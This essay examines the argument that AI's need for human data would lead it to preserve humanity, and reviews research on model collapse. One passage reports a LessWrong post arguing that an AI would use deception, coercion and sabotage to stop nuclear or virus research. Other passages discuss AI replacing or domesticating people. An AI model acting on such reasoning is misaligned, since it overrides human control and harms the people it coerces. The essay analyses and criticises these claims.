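# Does AI's need for human data tie it to humanity?

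## What is the argument, and what human data does it concern?

Some writers argue that advanced AI will always need humanity. AI systems learn from material that people produce, and on this view they will keep needing more of it, so an AI that killed people off or ruined their lives would cut off its own supply. It would therefore have a selfish reason to keep humanity alive and well, whether or not it had good values.

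Human data here means the text, demonstrations, ratings and records of behaviour that people produce and developers use to train AI systems. Recent versions of the argument rely on model collapse, the degradation that occurs when developers train successive generations of models on earlier models' output. The underlying idea dates back to at least 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler included a version of it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper.

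"Human data" is a loose term, though. It covers both an encyclopaedia article from 2009 and a click from this morning, and needing the article has very different consequences from needing the click.

### Where people enter the making of a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages that often overlap in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Before training starts, developers and data workers collect examples from the internet, clean them and put them into a standard format. They filter out harmful text, delete duplicates and try to balance topics and sources. This stage already relies on both the people who wrote the text, mostly for each other rather than for a model, and the people whose job is to prepare it.

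Pretraining comes next. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given passage. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that really did come next. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the human writer in fact wrote. Nobody has to label anything, because the next word of the text is the right answer, and this is why pretraining can absorb so much. The anthropologist Martin Mills (2025), in *Replaced by bots?*, cites an estimate of 30 trillion datapoints for a single Meta model then in development.

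A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the model with examples, ratings or rewards. In the simplest of these stages, someone writes a good answer to a request and the model trains on that example, with the same loss as in pretraining.

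Preference ratings work differently. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers answer A, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model can score any number of answers that no person will read, so a limited number of human choices can guide training on many more answers.

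Developers need experts to grade answers when an ordinary rater cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Physicians grade medical answers, for example, and mathematicians grade proofs. People also produce data when they use the model. They accept or delete suggested code, rephrase a question that went badly, press a thumbs-down button, or give up and leave. Developers can use records of all these actions in the next round of training.

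The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data curation and some methods of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) "currently involve large amounts of human labour" for labelling. The word "currently" leaves open whether this will last. A news article on the same document, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. The question of human data therefore shifts partly from old web pages to ratings and expert work, but also to verifiable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. People may have written the problems used with these rewards, but no person judges the answers.

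### Stock and flow, skill and people

Human data consists of a stock already in storage and a flow that living people add each year. For any one model, fresh human data is whatever people produced after its training.

The argument needs this distinction more than any other, yet it is the one its supporters most often leave out. Keeping the stock of existing data requires disks and electricity, but not the people who wrote it, many of whom are dead. An AI that needed only the stock would have a reason to look after the archives but, as far as data goes, no reason to look after people. So evidence that AI "needs human data" supports the argument only if it shows a need for the flow of new data.

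Mills blurs this distinction when he writes that dependence on human product is "required every time an AI performs a calculation". That is incorrect, because a model's parameters can stay as they are after training, and the model answers from them without going back to the text it learned from. Without access to the flow, it would keep working but lack new information, such as a law that changed last month or the current price of eggs. Mills also reports estimates that AI developers would run through the high-quality human data as early as late 2026. This means they would have no unused text left, but they could still train the next model on the old text.

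How quickly the stock goes out of date depends on its subject. A second distinction is therefore between data for skill, which makes a system more capable in general, and data about people, from which it learns what they want, believe and do. Suppose someone on a forum asks how to stop a tap dripping, gets an answer, misunderstands it, and finally reports success. The exchange contains facts about washers and water pressure, which a robot with a wrench could discover by itself. It also contains facts about the person asking that the robot could not discover by experimenting with taps, such as the words a beginner uses for a valve, which step confused them, and that they wanted a cheap fix and not a lecture.

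Some data falls almost entirely on one side. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 147,000 known structures, by Mills's count. People did the laboratory work, but the structures are facts about proteins. The sorting below is rough, and most kinds of human data fall partly on each side.

| Kind of human data | Stock or flow? | Skill or people? |
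| --- | --- | --- |
| Written text | A very large stock, with a yearly flow on top | Both, often in the same sentence |
| Worked examples | Flow when commissioned, stock ever after | Mostly skill, plus the manner people expect |
| Preference ratings | Largely flow: ratings of an old model's answers reveal less about a new model's mistakes | Mostly people |
| Expert grading | Largely flow, for the same reason | Mostly skill |
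| Records of use | Flow | Mostly people |

A system needs up-to-date data about people only as long as it deals with them. This is a difficulty for the argument, because that is the data for which living people look hardest to replace. People keep changing after an archive is made. A bookshop's recommendation software, for example, has to track this year's tastes because the shop sells to this year's readers. Without those readers, the software would have no source for this data, but it would also have no use for it. Data for skill, by contrast, would be useful to nearly any AI with nearly any goal, but an archive or an experiment might supply it.

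### The four premises

To get from "AI learns from people" to "AI will look after people", four things have to hold:

1. Capable AI needs human data.
2. The need lasts as AI improves.
3. Only living people can meet it, so archives and substitutes do not suffice.
4. An AI with this need would preserve people and treat them well.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

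The evidence for premise 1 is current practice, and there is plenty of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, lists access to larger and better datasets, more computing power and better algorithms as the drivers of recent progress. But the fact that developers use human data doesn't show that they need it. Human text has been abundant and cheap, so they would have used it even if something else would have worked.

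Premise 2 is about change over time, so the useful evidence is in trends: how much human data each generation of models needs to reach a given level of skill, and which jobs developers have already moved from people to machines. But the argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, and trends among present systems, in either direction, are a weak guide to it.

Controlled experiments can help test premise 3. Researchers can vary only the source of the data, or compare models trained with human ratings to models trained with AI feedback (ratings or critiques from another model). Suppose models trained only on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or altered, do worse than models trained on human text. That would show that human text is useful, but not that it has to be new, because the experiment removed the archive of existing human text as well as any new text. A test of premise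 3 has to keep the archive and remove only the new human data.

The evidence on premise 4 comes from economic and historical cases in which a stronger party needed something from a weaker one, and from theory about how an agent with a given goal would behave. Training runs provide no evidence on it. The premise contains two claims, and the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, a farmer has good reason to keep a flock of hens in existence, but many hens have terrible lives.

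### "They will need us", from 1863 to 2025

Samuel Butler published the letter "Darwin Among the Machines" in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius (reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*). He supposed that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would eventually succeed humanity. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would depend on people to feed and repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, help them reproduce. He reasoned that if every animal in Britain except humans died and foreign trade stopped, a fearful number of people would die, and that machines would be as badly off or worse if humanity died out.

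Butler himself saw that machines would depend on us for the continuance of their species only until they could reproduce. He thought people would work to give them that ability because it was in people's interest, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. He therefore accepted premise 1 and doubted premise 2. The letter, which is at least half a joke, ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Two years later he wrote to the same paper that a "previous correspondent" had been wrong to treat machines as separate beings, because they were additional limbs of the human body. If so, machines have no needs of their own, and any need for human data belongs to the people who own them.

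The claim then appeared occasionally but received little careful treatment. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was drafting a survey of responses to AI risk, publicly asked for examples. He had only two sources, one of them Butler, to put under the heading "They Will Need Us". People offered him several more ideas, including that AIs would study the history of their origins to understand the world, and that humanity would serve as a backup, able to build machines again if the machines ever failed.

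Sotala's request included the condition that destroying humanity would have to mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He wanted to keep the claim apart from the argument for trade, which rests on comparative advantage and needs much less. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuit boards or write 10 reports, and a person can make one board or write one report. The AI gives up 10 boards for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one, so if the person writes reports and sells them to the AI for five boards each, both gain. The person supplies nothing irreplaceable in this trade but, given that they exist, gives up fewer boards per report than the AI does.

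*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), explains why this gives people little protection. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.) The argument for trade assumes that AIs would lack the will or the opportunity to get rid of people and replace them with a better trading partner. In the example, the AI could use the person's land and energy to run a second copy of itself, which would produce 10 reports an hour. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a historical case from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

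The irreplaceability condition would block this reply. If people supply something that no other partner can, replacing them is a loss however efficient the replacement is. Human data is the modern candidate, and it's a better one than Butler's, since building a machine that assembles machines is an engineering problem with no obvious barrier. But to meet the condition, people must be the only possible source of the data AI needs, not just a good source, or even the best or cheapest.

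*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a superhuman AI whose only goal was to learn and grow would also aim to keep humans alive. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. It usually features in arguments that AI is dangerous. The post claims that human survival would be among this AI's intermediate goals because people are sources of information, diversity and creativity, can provide feedback and challenge, and maintain the electricity supply. The AI would therefore step in to stop nuclear proliferation or dangerous virus research, by persuasion or, if necessary, by deception, coercion and sabotage.

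This version of the argument depends mostly on the goal it assumes. An AI whose only goal is to learn has some reason to keep anything it can learn from, but the post gives no reason to expect AIs with that goal. Even if an AI had that goal, the post doesn't address how much it could still learn from people, compared with everything else in the universe, after reading all they had written. The post also doesn't separate the need for information from the need for electricians, which is the same as Butler's and would end when robots could do the maintenance.

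A 2024 paper in *Nature* made model collapse widely known, and popular versions of the argument have since had what looks like an experimental basis. Mills's essay in *Times Higher Education* is a good example. He argues that AI output ends up on the web, where nobody can reliably identify it, so the next models train on it as if people had written it and the errors compound. He concludes that "AI cannot replace us because it depends so deeply on what we do", and adds that people are no more AI's rivals than wheat or dairy cattle are humanity's. Butler had used livestock to make the same point. The LessWrong post does too, and one commenter replied by describing what happens to battery hens.

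Mills also describes how AI companies have behaved while they needed human data. Meta used a pirate library and faced lawsuits from writers and publishers, and artists began to withdraw their work from the internet. Mills warns that the industry is damaging its own supply, and he may be right. The companies' behavior is also a small piece of evidence against premise 4, since they knew they needed human writing and still took it without looking after the writers.

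### A modest claim and a strong one

Mills mainly wants universities to bargain collectively with AI companies over training data, and the companies to pay for it. His proposal requires only the modest claim that developers benefit from human data, not the stronger claim that AI can never do without it. People easily mistake the modest claim for the stronger one because, in ordinary speech, "AI needs us" can mean either.

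Let Q(A, F, S, C) be the capability a developer can reach with an archive A of human data, a flow F of fresh human data, synthetic data S and computing power C. The modest claim is that Q rises when F rises and A, S and C stay the same. The strong claim is that if F is zero, Q stays below some level that matters, whatever the values of A, S and C and however good the methods become. The modest claim can be true even if the strong one is false, because fresh human data can improve capability without being necessary to reach that level.

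The two claims also require different evidence. The fact that a developer pays for expert grading is decent evidence for the modest claim. The strong claim is that something is impossible for all future systems, so no list of things today's systems do badly can prove it. Proving it would take a principled reason why the information in fresh human data has no other source. The strong claim would be much weaker if even one system reached a high level of general skill without any fresh human data, or kept improving after the supply stopped.

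There are cases between these two. Fresh human data might be dispensable but so useful that doing without it would set an AI back by decades, or it might be indispensable for a few narrow purposes and irrelevant to the rest. Either would give an AI some reason to keep some people around for some time. But that protection would depend on how much the data was worth to the AI compared with the resources needed to keep the people who supply it. A promise that AI will *always* need humanity therefore requires the strong claim, and the finding people most often cite for it is model collapse.

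## What happens when models are trained on their own output?

When each model learns from text that the previous model wrote, it may copy that model fairly well. But every copy introduces small errors, and later copies inherit them.

### How the information gets lost

Suppose one word in every 1,000 of human text is "heron", and a very simple language model stores nothing except the frequency of each word in its training data. If that data is a sample of 1,000 words, each of them has a 0.999 chance of being some other word. The chance that "heron" is missing altogether is

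0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A model trained on such a sample gives "heron" a frequency of zero and never writes it, so the word can't be in the training data of any later model. If "heron" does get into the sample, it may be there three times by luck, and the next model then treats it as three times as common as it really is. A word's frequency can drift up or down like this in each generation unless it has already reached zero.

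Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If the first sample should contain a word λ times on average, the chance that the word has gone after k generations is about

exp(−λ·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

For "heron", at one word in 1,000, the formula gives these figures:

| Words in each sample | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
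| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100,000 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

So collapse can be very slow. The time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words might survive a very large number of generations. The words in danger are the rare ones, which make up the tail of the distribution. Much of what makes a large model useful is in that tail, such as facts about small towns and unusual diseases.

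After enough generations, even common words disappear. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), the *Nature* paper behind most popular accounts of collapse, proves that this kind of chain must end with a model that produces one word forever. The chance that a given word is the one that remains equals its original frequency, so "heron" has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

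Real language models don't just count words. They give at least a little probability to nearly every token, so a lost word could come back. But its new frequency would be the model's guess, with no human text behind it. A general result called the data processing inequality covers this case too. Each dataset in the chain depends on the human source only through the dataset before it, and so

I(human source; dataset k+1) ≤ I(human source; dataset k),

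where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This holds for a model of any size, however clever its design, as long as nothing else enters the loop. It limits only what later models can learn about the original source, though. They could still gain information from somewhere else, for example from an experiment or a proof checker.

The same thing happens with quantities. Take a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance σ², draw n numbers from it, and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those n numbers most probable. The fitted variance is on average a little too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

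average fitted variance = (1 − 1/n)·σ².

Each new generation fits a curve to n numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. For n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 generations 0.99^100, or about 37%, is left. With a million numbers per generation, 100 generations would remove about 0.01% of the variance.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance. This makes the variance right on average, but the curve still collapses. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and products of such factors tend to shrink. If a sum of money goes up by half one day and down by half the next, a quarter of it is gone, although the two changes average zero. In a few runs, the variance grows large enough to keep the average up for a while, but it eventually goes to zero in every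 run. Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 runs with n = 100, and the spread tended to zero in all of them. The means ended up in different places because each refit also shifts the mean slightly, so a run ends as a narrow spike at a more or less arbitrary value.

Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides finite samples. First, a model may be unable to represent the data. If a restaurant's customers arrive around 1 pm and around 7 pm, the best single bell curve has its peak near 4 pm, when the place is empty, and more data won't help. Second, the training procedure may not find the right fit, even if the model could represent the data. An overfitted model, for instance, can give high probability to cases that were never in the data. It then generates those cases, and the next model trains on them as if they were real. A more powerful model may cancel some of the sampling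 noise or copy it more faithfully, so added power can reduce collapse or worsen it.

### The jackrabbit experiment

Shumailov and colleagues circulated a first version of their work in 2023. They tested language models using OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. They measured its performance by its perplexity on a separate test text. Perplexity is exp(L/T), where T is the number of tokens in the test text and L is the sum of −log p over those tokens, with p the probability the model gave each one. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia text, OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning on that collection and 34 afterward.

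The researchers cut the Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, had that model continue the same human-written blocks, and repeated the process for up to nine generations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

In one version of the experiment, models after the first generation trained on none of the original text. The paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Added to the score of 34 for the model trained on human text, that would put the later models at about 54 to 62, which is clearly worse but still far better than the untuned model's 115. In the other version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the paper reports only minor degradation. That 10% was existing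 human text, not new writing produced for the experiment.

The averages don't show how the models' output changed. Later generations produced more and more text that the first model rated as highly probable, as the tail of the distribution disappeared. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written, because new errors had built up over successive generations.

Most news stories used the same example, in which the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The first model, trained only on human text, also did poorly. It continued the passage with an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". The researchers also tested whether this kind of repetition was causing the collapse by penalising repeated phrases when the models generated text.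 The later models did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

This test was mild in some ways, because the prompts were still human text and every generation started from a model already trained on human text. But the models wrote their continuations using beam search instead of random sampling, which made the test harsher. Beam search keeps the few most probable continuations and drops the rest, so it cuts off part of the tail in every generation, even before any sampling error. It's hard to tell how these effects balance out, so the 20 to 28 points aren't a forecast for any other system. The researchers wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions.

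### Three kinds of loop for images

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first posted in July 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained image models from scratch. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. The researchers' models included StyleGAN2, trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Diffusion models make images by gradually removing noise.

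They compared three loops, which differ in the real data that each new generation gets:

| Loop | Training data for each new model | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully synthetic | Only images from earlier models | Quality and diversity both fell |
| Synthetic augmentation | The original real images, plus images from earlier models | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Newly drawn real images, plus images from the previous model | With enough real images, no continuing decline |

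In the fully synthetic loop, the faces generated by the first model had faint cross-hatching, which got stronger with each generation and was clearly visible by the fifth. The generated digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

Those results are for unbiased sampling, where the model generates images in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. In practice, people usually prefer cleaner images, and most generators have a setting that keeps the output close to the most typical cases. With that setting turned up, the digits stayed legible, but diversity fell faster. After ten generations, the model was producing roughly one version of each digit, a loss that would not have been visible in single images.

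The synthetic augmentation result is the best experimental support here for the idea that AI needs a continuing supply of human data, because the models got worse even though all the original human data stayed in their training sets. However, in the StyleGAN2 version, the researchers added more synthetic images with every generation while keeping the number of real images at 70,000, so the real share kept falling. Later studies that also kept the old data got different results, and whether an archive of human data is enough depends a good deal on the ratio of real to synthetic data.

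In the fresh data loop, performance settled at a level that depended on how much real and synthetic data each generation got, not on how good the first model was. Small amounts of synthetic data improved performance because they carried over information from real images in earlier rounds. Too much synthetic data reduced it, at least when the sampling favoured typical cases.

In this experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues used "fresh" to mean real examples that the loop hadn't used yet. The handwritten digits came from a standard collection that dates from the 1990s. The experiment used 2,000 real digits per generation, so an archive of 60,000 would last for 30 generations without repeating any image and without anyone writing new ones. The result shows that the loop needs real examples from outside it, which can come from living people or from a large enough stock of unused material.

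### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. Ilia Shumailov told Gizmodo, for *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn*, that models first do worse on minority data and later break down fully. The jackrabbits and the illegible digits are examples of late collapse.

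Early collapse is much harder to spot than late collapse because the usual scores are averages, and rare cases contribute little to an average. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of ordinary questions and 60% of questions about rare subjects, which make up 1% of the test. If its successor gets all the rare questions wrong, the overall score drops by only 0.6 percentage points. A small improvement on ordinary questions would more than offset that drop.

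Testing the rare category separately doesn't always help, because a developer who only counts its members can miss changes within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a generator of clothing images for six rounds on mixtures of real and generated pictures, slightly disturbing some of the generated ones before each round. Bags were the rare category. At the end, an automatic classifier still labelled over a fifth of the output as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, while images near the border between bags and other items had drifted into the category and kept the count up.

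Early collapse matters more than late collapse to the argument that AI will always need people. A developer would discard a model that wrote about jackrabbits when asked about churches, but could easily release one that had gradually lost its information about a small language and was otherwise as good as ever. That model could then generate training data for its successor.

### What the experiments assume

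The theory in the *Nature* paper starts from a general recipe for the data of the next generation:

next dataset = α·(new model's output) + β·(previous dataset) + γ·(original human data),

where α, β and γ are shares that add up to 1. The proofs then set β and γ to zero, so that every dataset comes entirely from the newest model and all the older data is gone. (The published article had the wrong letters in this condition, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put right.) The proofs are sound for that case, but it's an odd thing for a developer to do. It would mean deleting Wikipedia, the digitised libraries and all the old web pages each time a new model came out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a response to this early work, makes the same objection and argues that in reality data accumulates. Even in the simplified models, Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*,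 shows that collapse depends on the data neither growing fast enough nor staying in use.

The experiments also use the models' output more or less as it comes, without anyone reading it or any program removing the worst of it. Real developers filter their data, and even a crude filter would catch a list of jackrabbits in an article on architecture. But filtering can also do harm, since a filter that selects for typical text removes more of the tail. This happened to the digits when the sampling favoured clean images. Whether filtering helps therefore depends on what the filter selects for, and some filters can be worse than no filter.

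All these models are also small by current standards, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether size helps. Large models train on far more data, which slows the build-up of sampling error, but errors from imperfect training may not shrink at the same rate. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, an abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the research on language models as still fragmented, with differing measures of collapse and no standard tools. Applying a number from one experiment to a frontier model could therefore overstate or understate the effect.

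The last assumption, that nothing in these loops checks the output against the world, matters most for very capable AI. A model that writes computer programs can run them and keep only those that work, and the result of each run is information that wasn't in the model's training data. Because that information comes from outside, the data processing inequality no longer applies to the loop as a whole. Running programs won't recover the lost frequency of "heron" in human writing, since no program can test for that, but it may be all a system needs to get better at programming.

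The founding experiments show that a model can't serve indefinitely as its own only source of information about something else. No amount of computing power removes that limit. But it doesn't show that models need living people, because the runs that collapsed completely also had no archive and no outside check.

### Has collapse happened in a deployed model?

Since late 2022, developers have been training models partly on text from earlier models, mostly without meaning to. *The Collapse of GPT*, in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that this was inevitable because people had posted some of that text online, where it became training data for newer models.

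There is no good public evidence that training on model output has made a frontier model collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, from 2026, reports that it hasn't happened in any actively deployed system. Saachin Bhatt, who runs an AI consultancy, told Techopedia that there is no credible public evidence of it in the models people use. Neither source is strong, since one is a science news article and the other a consultant's opinion. But late collapse in a popular chatbot would be hard to hide from millions of users, so the lack of reports is some evidence against it.

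The lack of evidence counts for much less against early collapse, which users would hardly notice. Few generations have also passed since 2022, and the "heron" example shows how long a loss can take when the samples are large. The lack of evidence therefore fits equally well with collapse being preventable and with collapse being slow.

Bland, inaccurate or made-up answers are poor signs of model collapse, though Live Science suggests they might already show a minor form of it. The first OPT-125m model got its church wrong after training only on human text, and language models made things up long before there was much AI text on the web. Training a model on people's ratings can also make it bland, since its answers tend to become more alike even if people wrote all the training data. Sampling settings can have the same effect. A user can restore the variety by changing those settings because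 the model still contains it, whereas a collapsed model has lost it.

People also confuse odd habits with model collapse. Around April 2026, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins so often that users noticed, and some commentators called this a symptom of collapse. Drift over generations can make a rare word too common, as it did with "heron" in the samples that happened to contain it three times. But many other things in training can do the same, and one habit in one product isn't enough to identify the cause.

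A comparison between models would provide better evidence. A developer could train two models of the same size with the same method, one on web text from before November 2022 and the other on an equal amount of text from after it, then test both on rare facts, unusual phrasings and small languages that hadn't changed between the two periods. The models should be tested before any training on ratings, which would obscure the difference. If the second model did worse, and retraining it without the AI-written text closed the gap, that would be early collapse. Outsiders can't easily run this test because the companies that train the largest models rarely reveal what is in their data.

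## How much human data prevents model collapse, and must it be new?

Collapse was most severe in the experiments that deleted the human data after the first generation. Keeping that data greatly changes the outcome, and the arithmetic for a single average shows why.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Suppose each model learns only one number, the mean of a bell curve with a fixed variance s². The first model averages n human data points. Its estimate differs from the true mean by a random error e₁, which is zero on average and has variance s²/n.

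Under replacement, each later model trains on n points from the previous model and on nothing else. Those points scatter around the previous estimate, so the new model inherits the old error and adds its own. After t generations the estimate is off by e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ. The errors are independent, so their variances add up:

expected squared error = t·s²/n.

Under accumulation, each model trains on the original n human points plus n points from every earlier model. The newest batch makes up only 1/t of this pool, and it scatters around the average the pool already had. The new estimate mₜ therefore moves by only a fraction of the new error:

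mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t.

Squaring the error also squares the fraction, so

expected squared error = (s²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6)·s²/n.

The sum in brackets never reaches π²/6, about 1.645, however long the chain gets.

A developer could also discard the old data but have each model write a larger dataset, so that generation t trains on t·n points, as many as under accumulation. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which has no upper limit but rises very slowly. For n = 100, the expected squared errors are:

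| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 s² | 0.010 s² | 0.010 s² |
| 10 | 0.100 s² | 0.029 s² | 0.015 s² |
| 100 | 1.000 s² | 0.052 s² | 0.016 s² |
| 1,000 | 10.000 s² | 0.075 s² | 0.016 s² |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated pool is human, and training gives that 1% no special weight. The model still avoids collapse because all the synthetic points derive from the human data and each new generation's errors have less effect. But the 9,900 synthetic points don't improve the estimate, which is slightly worse than the first model's.

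Even a training loop that keeps no data from earlier generations can stay close to the truth if its datasets grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) works through an example in which every estimate is slightly biased in the same direction. In that example, it is enough for the datasets to grow a little faster than the square of the generation number, but noticeably slower growth is not enough. At that rate, generation 100 would need over 10,000 times as much data as generation 1.

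### Stories, molecules and faces

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. With T examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the formula is the same except that σ²d/(T − d − 1) replaces s²/n.

They also trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each generation wrote a new dataset as large as the original. For the smallest model, with 9 million parameters, the reported losses convert to these perplexities:

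| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulation | 6.2 | 5.7 | not reported |
| Replacement | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18 |
| Replacement with growing datasets | 6.2 | 8.8 | not reported |

Models with up to about 125 million parameters followed the same pattern. The small improvement under accumulation probably came from the extra training steps that a bigger pool required. When the researchers made the models stick more closely to their most probable words, perplexity rose to about 19,000 by generation 10 under replacement, but was 5.8 at generation 4 under accumulation.

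GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data that prevented collapse in this experiment was itself generated by larger models. The small models needed a fixed set of text that they hadn't generated themselves, but it didn't have to be written by humans.

The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. A model of how atoms are arranged in drug molecules kept a roughly constant error over eight generations of accumulation. For photographs of faces, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses from an input photograph, but it rarely generated them on its own. This looks like the beginning of early collapse, which accumulation slowed but didn't stop.

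*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similarly uneven effect on school mathematics in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data strengthened skills the model already had and weakened those it had barely learned. A bound on the average error gives little information about such differences between skills.

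Researchers also interpret the same results differently. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from their face generator that keeping a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the error in those results level off at a fairly low value.

### What counts as collapse

Part of this disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit. They found other researchers using it for output that narrows to one or a few types, for output that becomes uniformly random, and for the amplification of artifacts from earlier models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines it as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and cites a 2025 discussion by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues of how the definitions vary.

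Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. At generation 100, the accumulated pool in the example above holds 10,000 points. A model trained on 10,000 human points would have an expected squared error of 0.0001 s², while the accumulating model has 0.016 s², about 160 times as much. The accumulating model has avoided collapse if the term means a growing error, but it has collapsed badly compared with a model that had real data throughout.

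*Collapse or Thrive*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, supports the view that collapse can be contained. It covers Gaussian models (bell curves in any number of dimensions) and kernel methods, which rely on similarity to stored examples. According to Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, it found that models degrade without limit when synthetic data replaces earlier data, but only to a limited extent when the data accumulates. A bounded error can still be large, so this finding is compatible with a study in which the same model counts as collapsed because it performs worse than one trained on real data.

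### Can 1% of synthetic data ruin a model?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report a result that sounds much worse, that as little as 1% synthetic data can make a model collapse. They count a model as collapsed when larger training sets no longer improve it. They studied linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, and a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns.

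The reason is simple in the linear case. With plenty of data, the model learns roughly a weighted average of the rule behind the real examples and the slightly wrong rule behind the synthetic ones. If the synthetic share is p, the model misses the true rule by p times the gap between the two rules. Its squared error can't fall below about

p²·D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. This floor doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, provided the synthetic share stays the same.

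But the floor is only a ten-thousandth of D at p = 1%, compared with a quarter of D at p = 50%. So in this formula, 1% synthetic data does limit what more data can achieve, though the limit is very close to perfect unless the synthetic data is terrible. Such a limit is easily confused with a large drop in performance. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that "Even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce" collapse, right after describing collapse as a general loss of performance.

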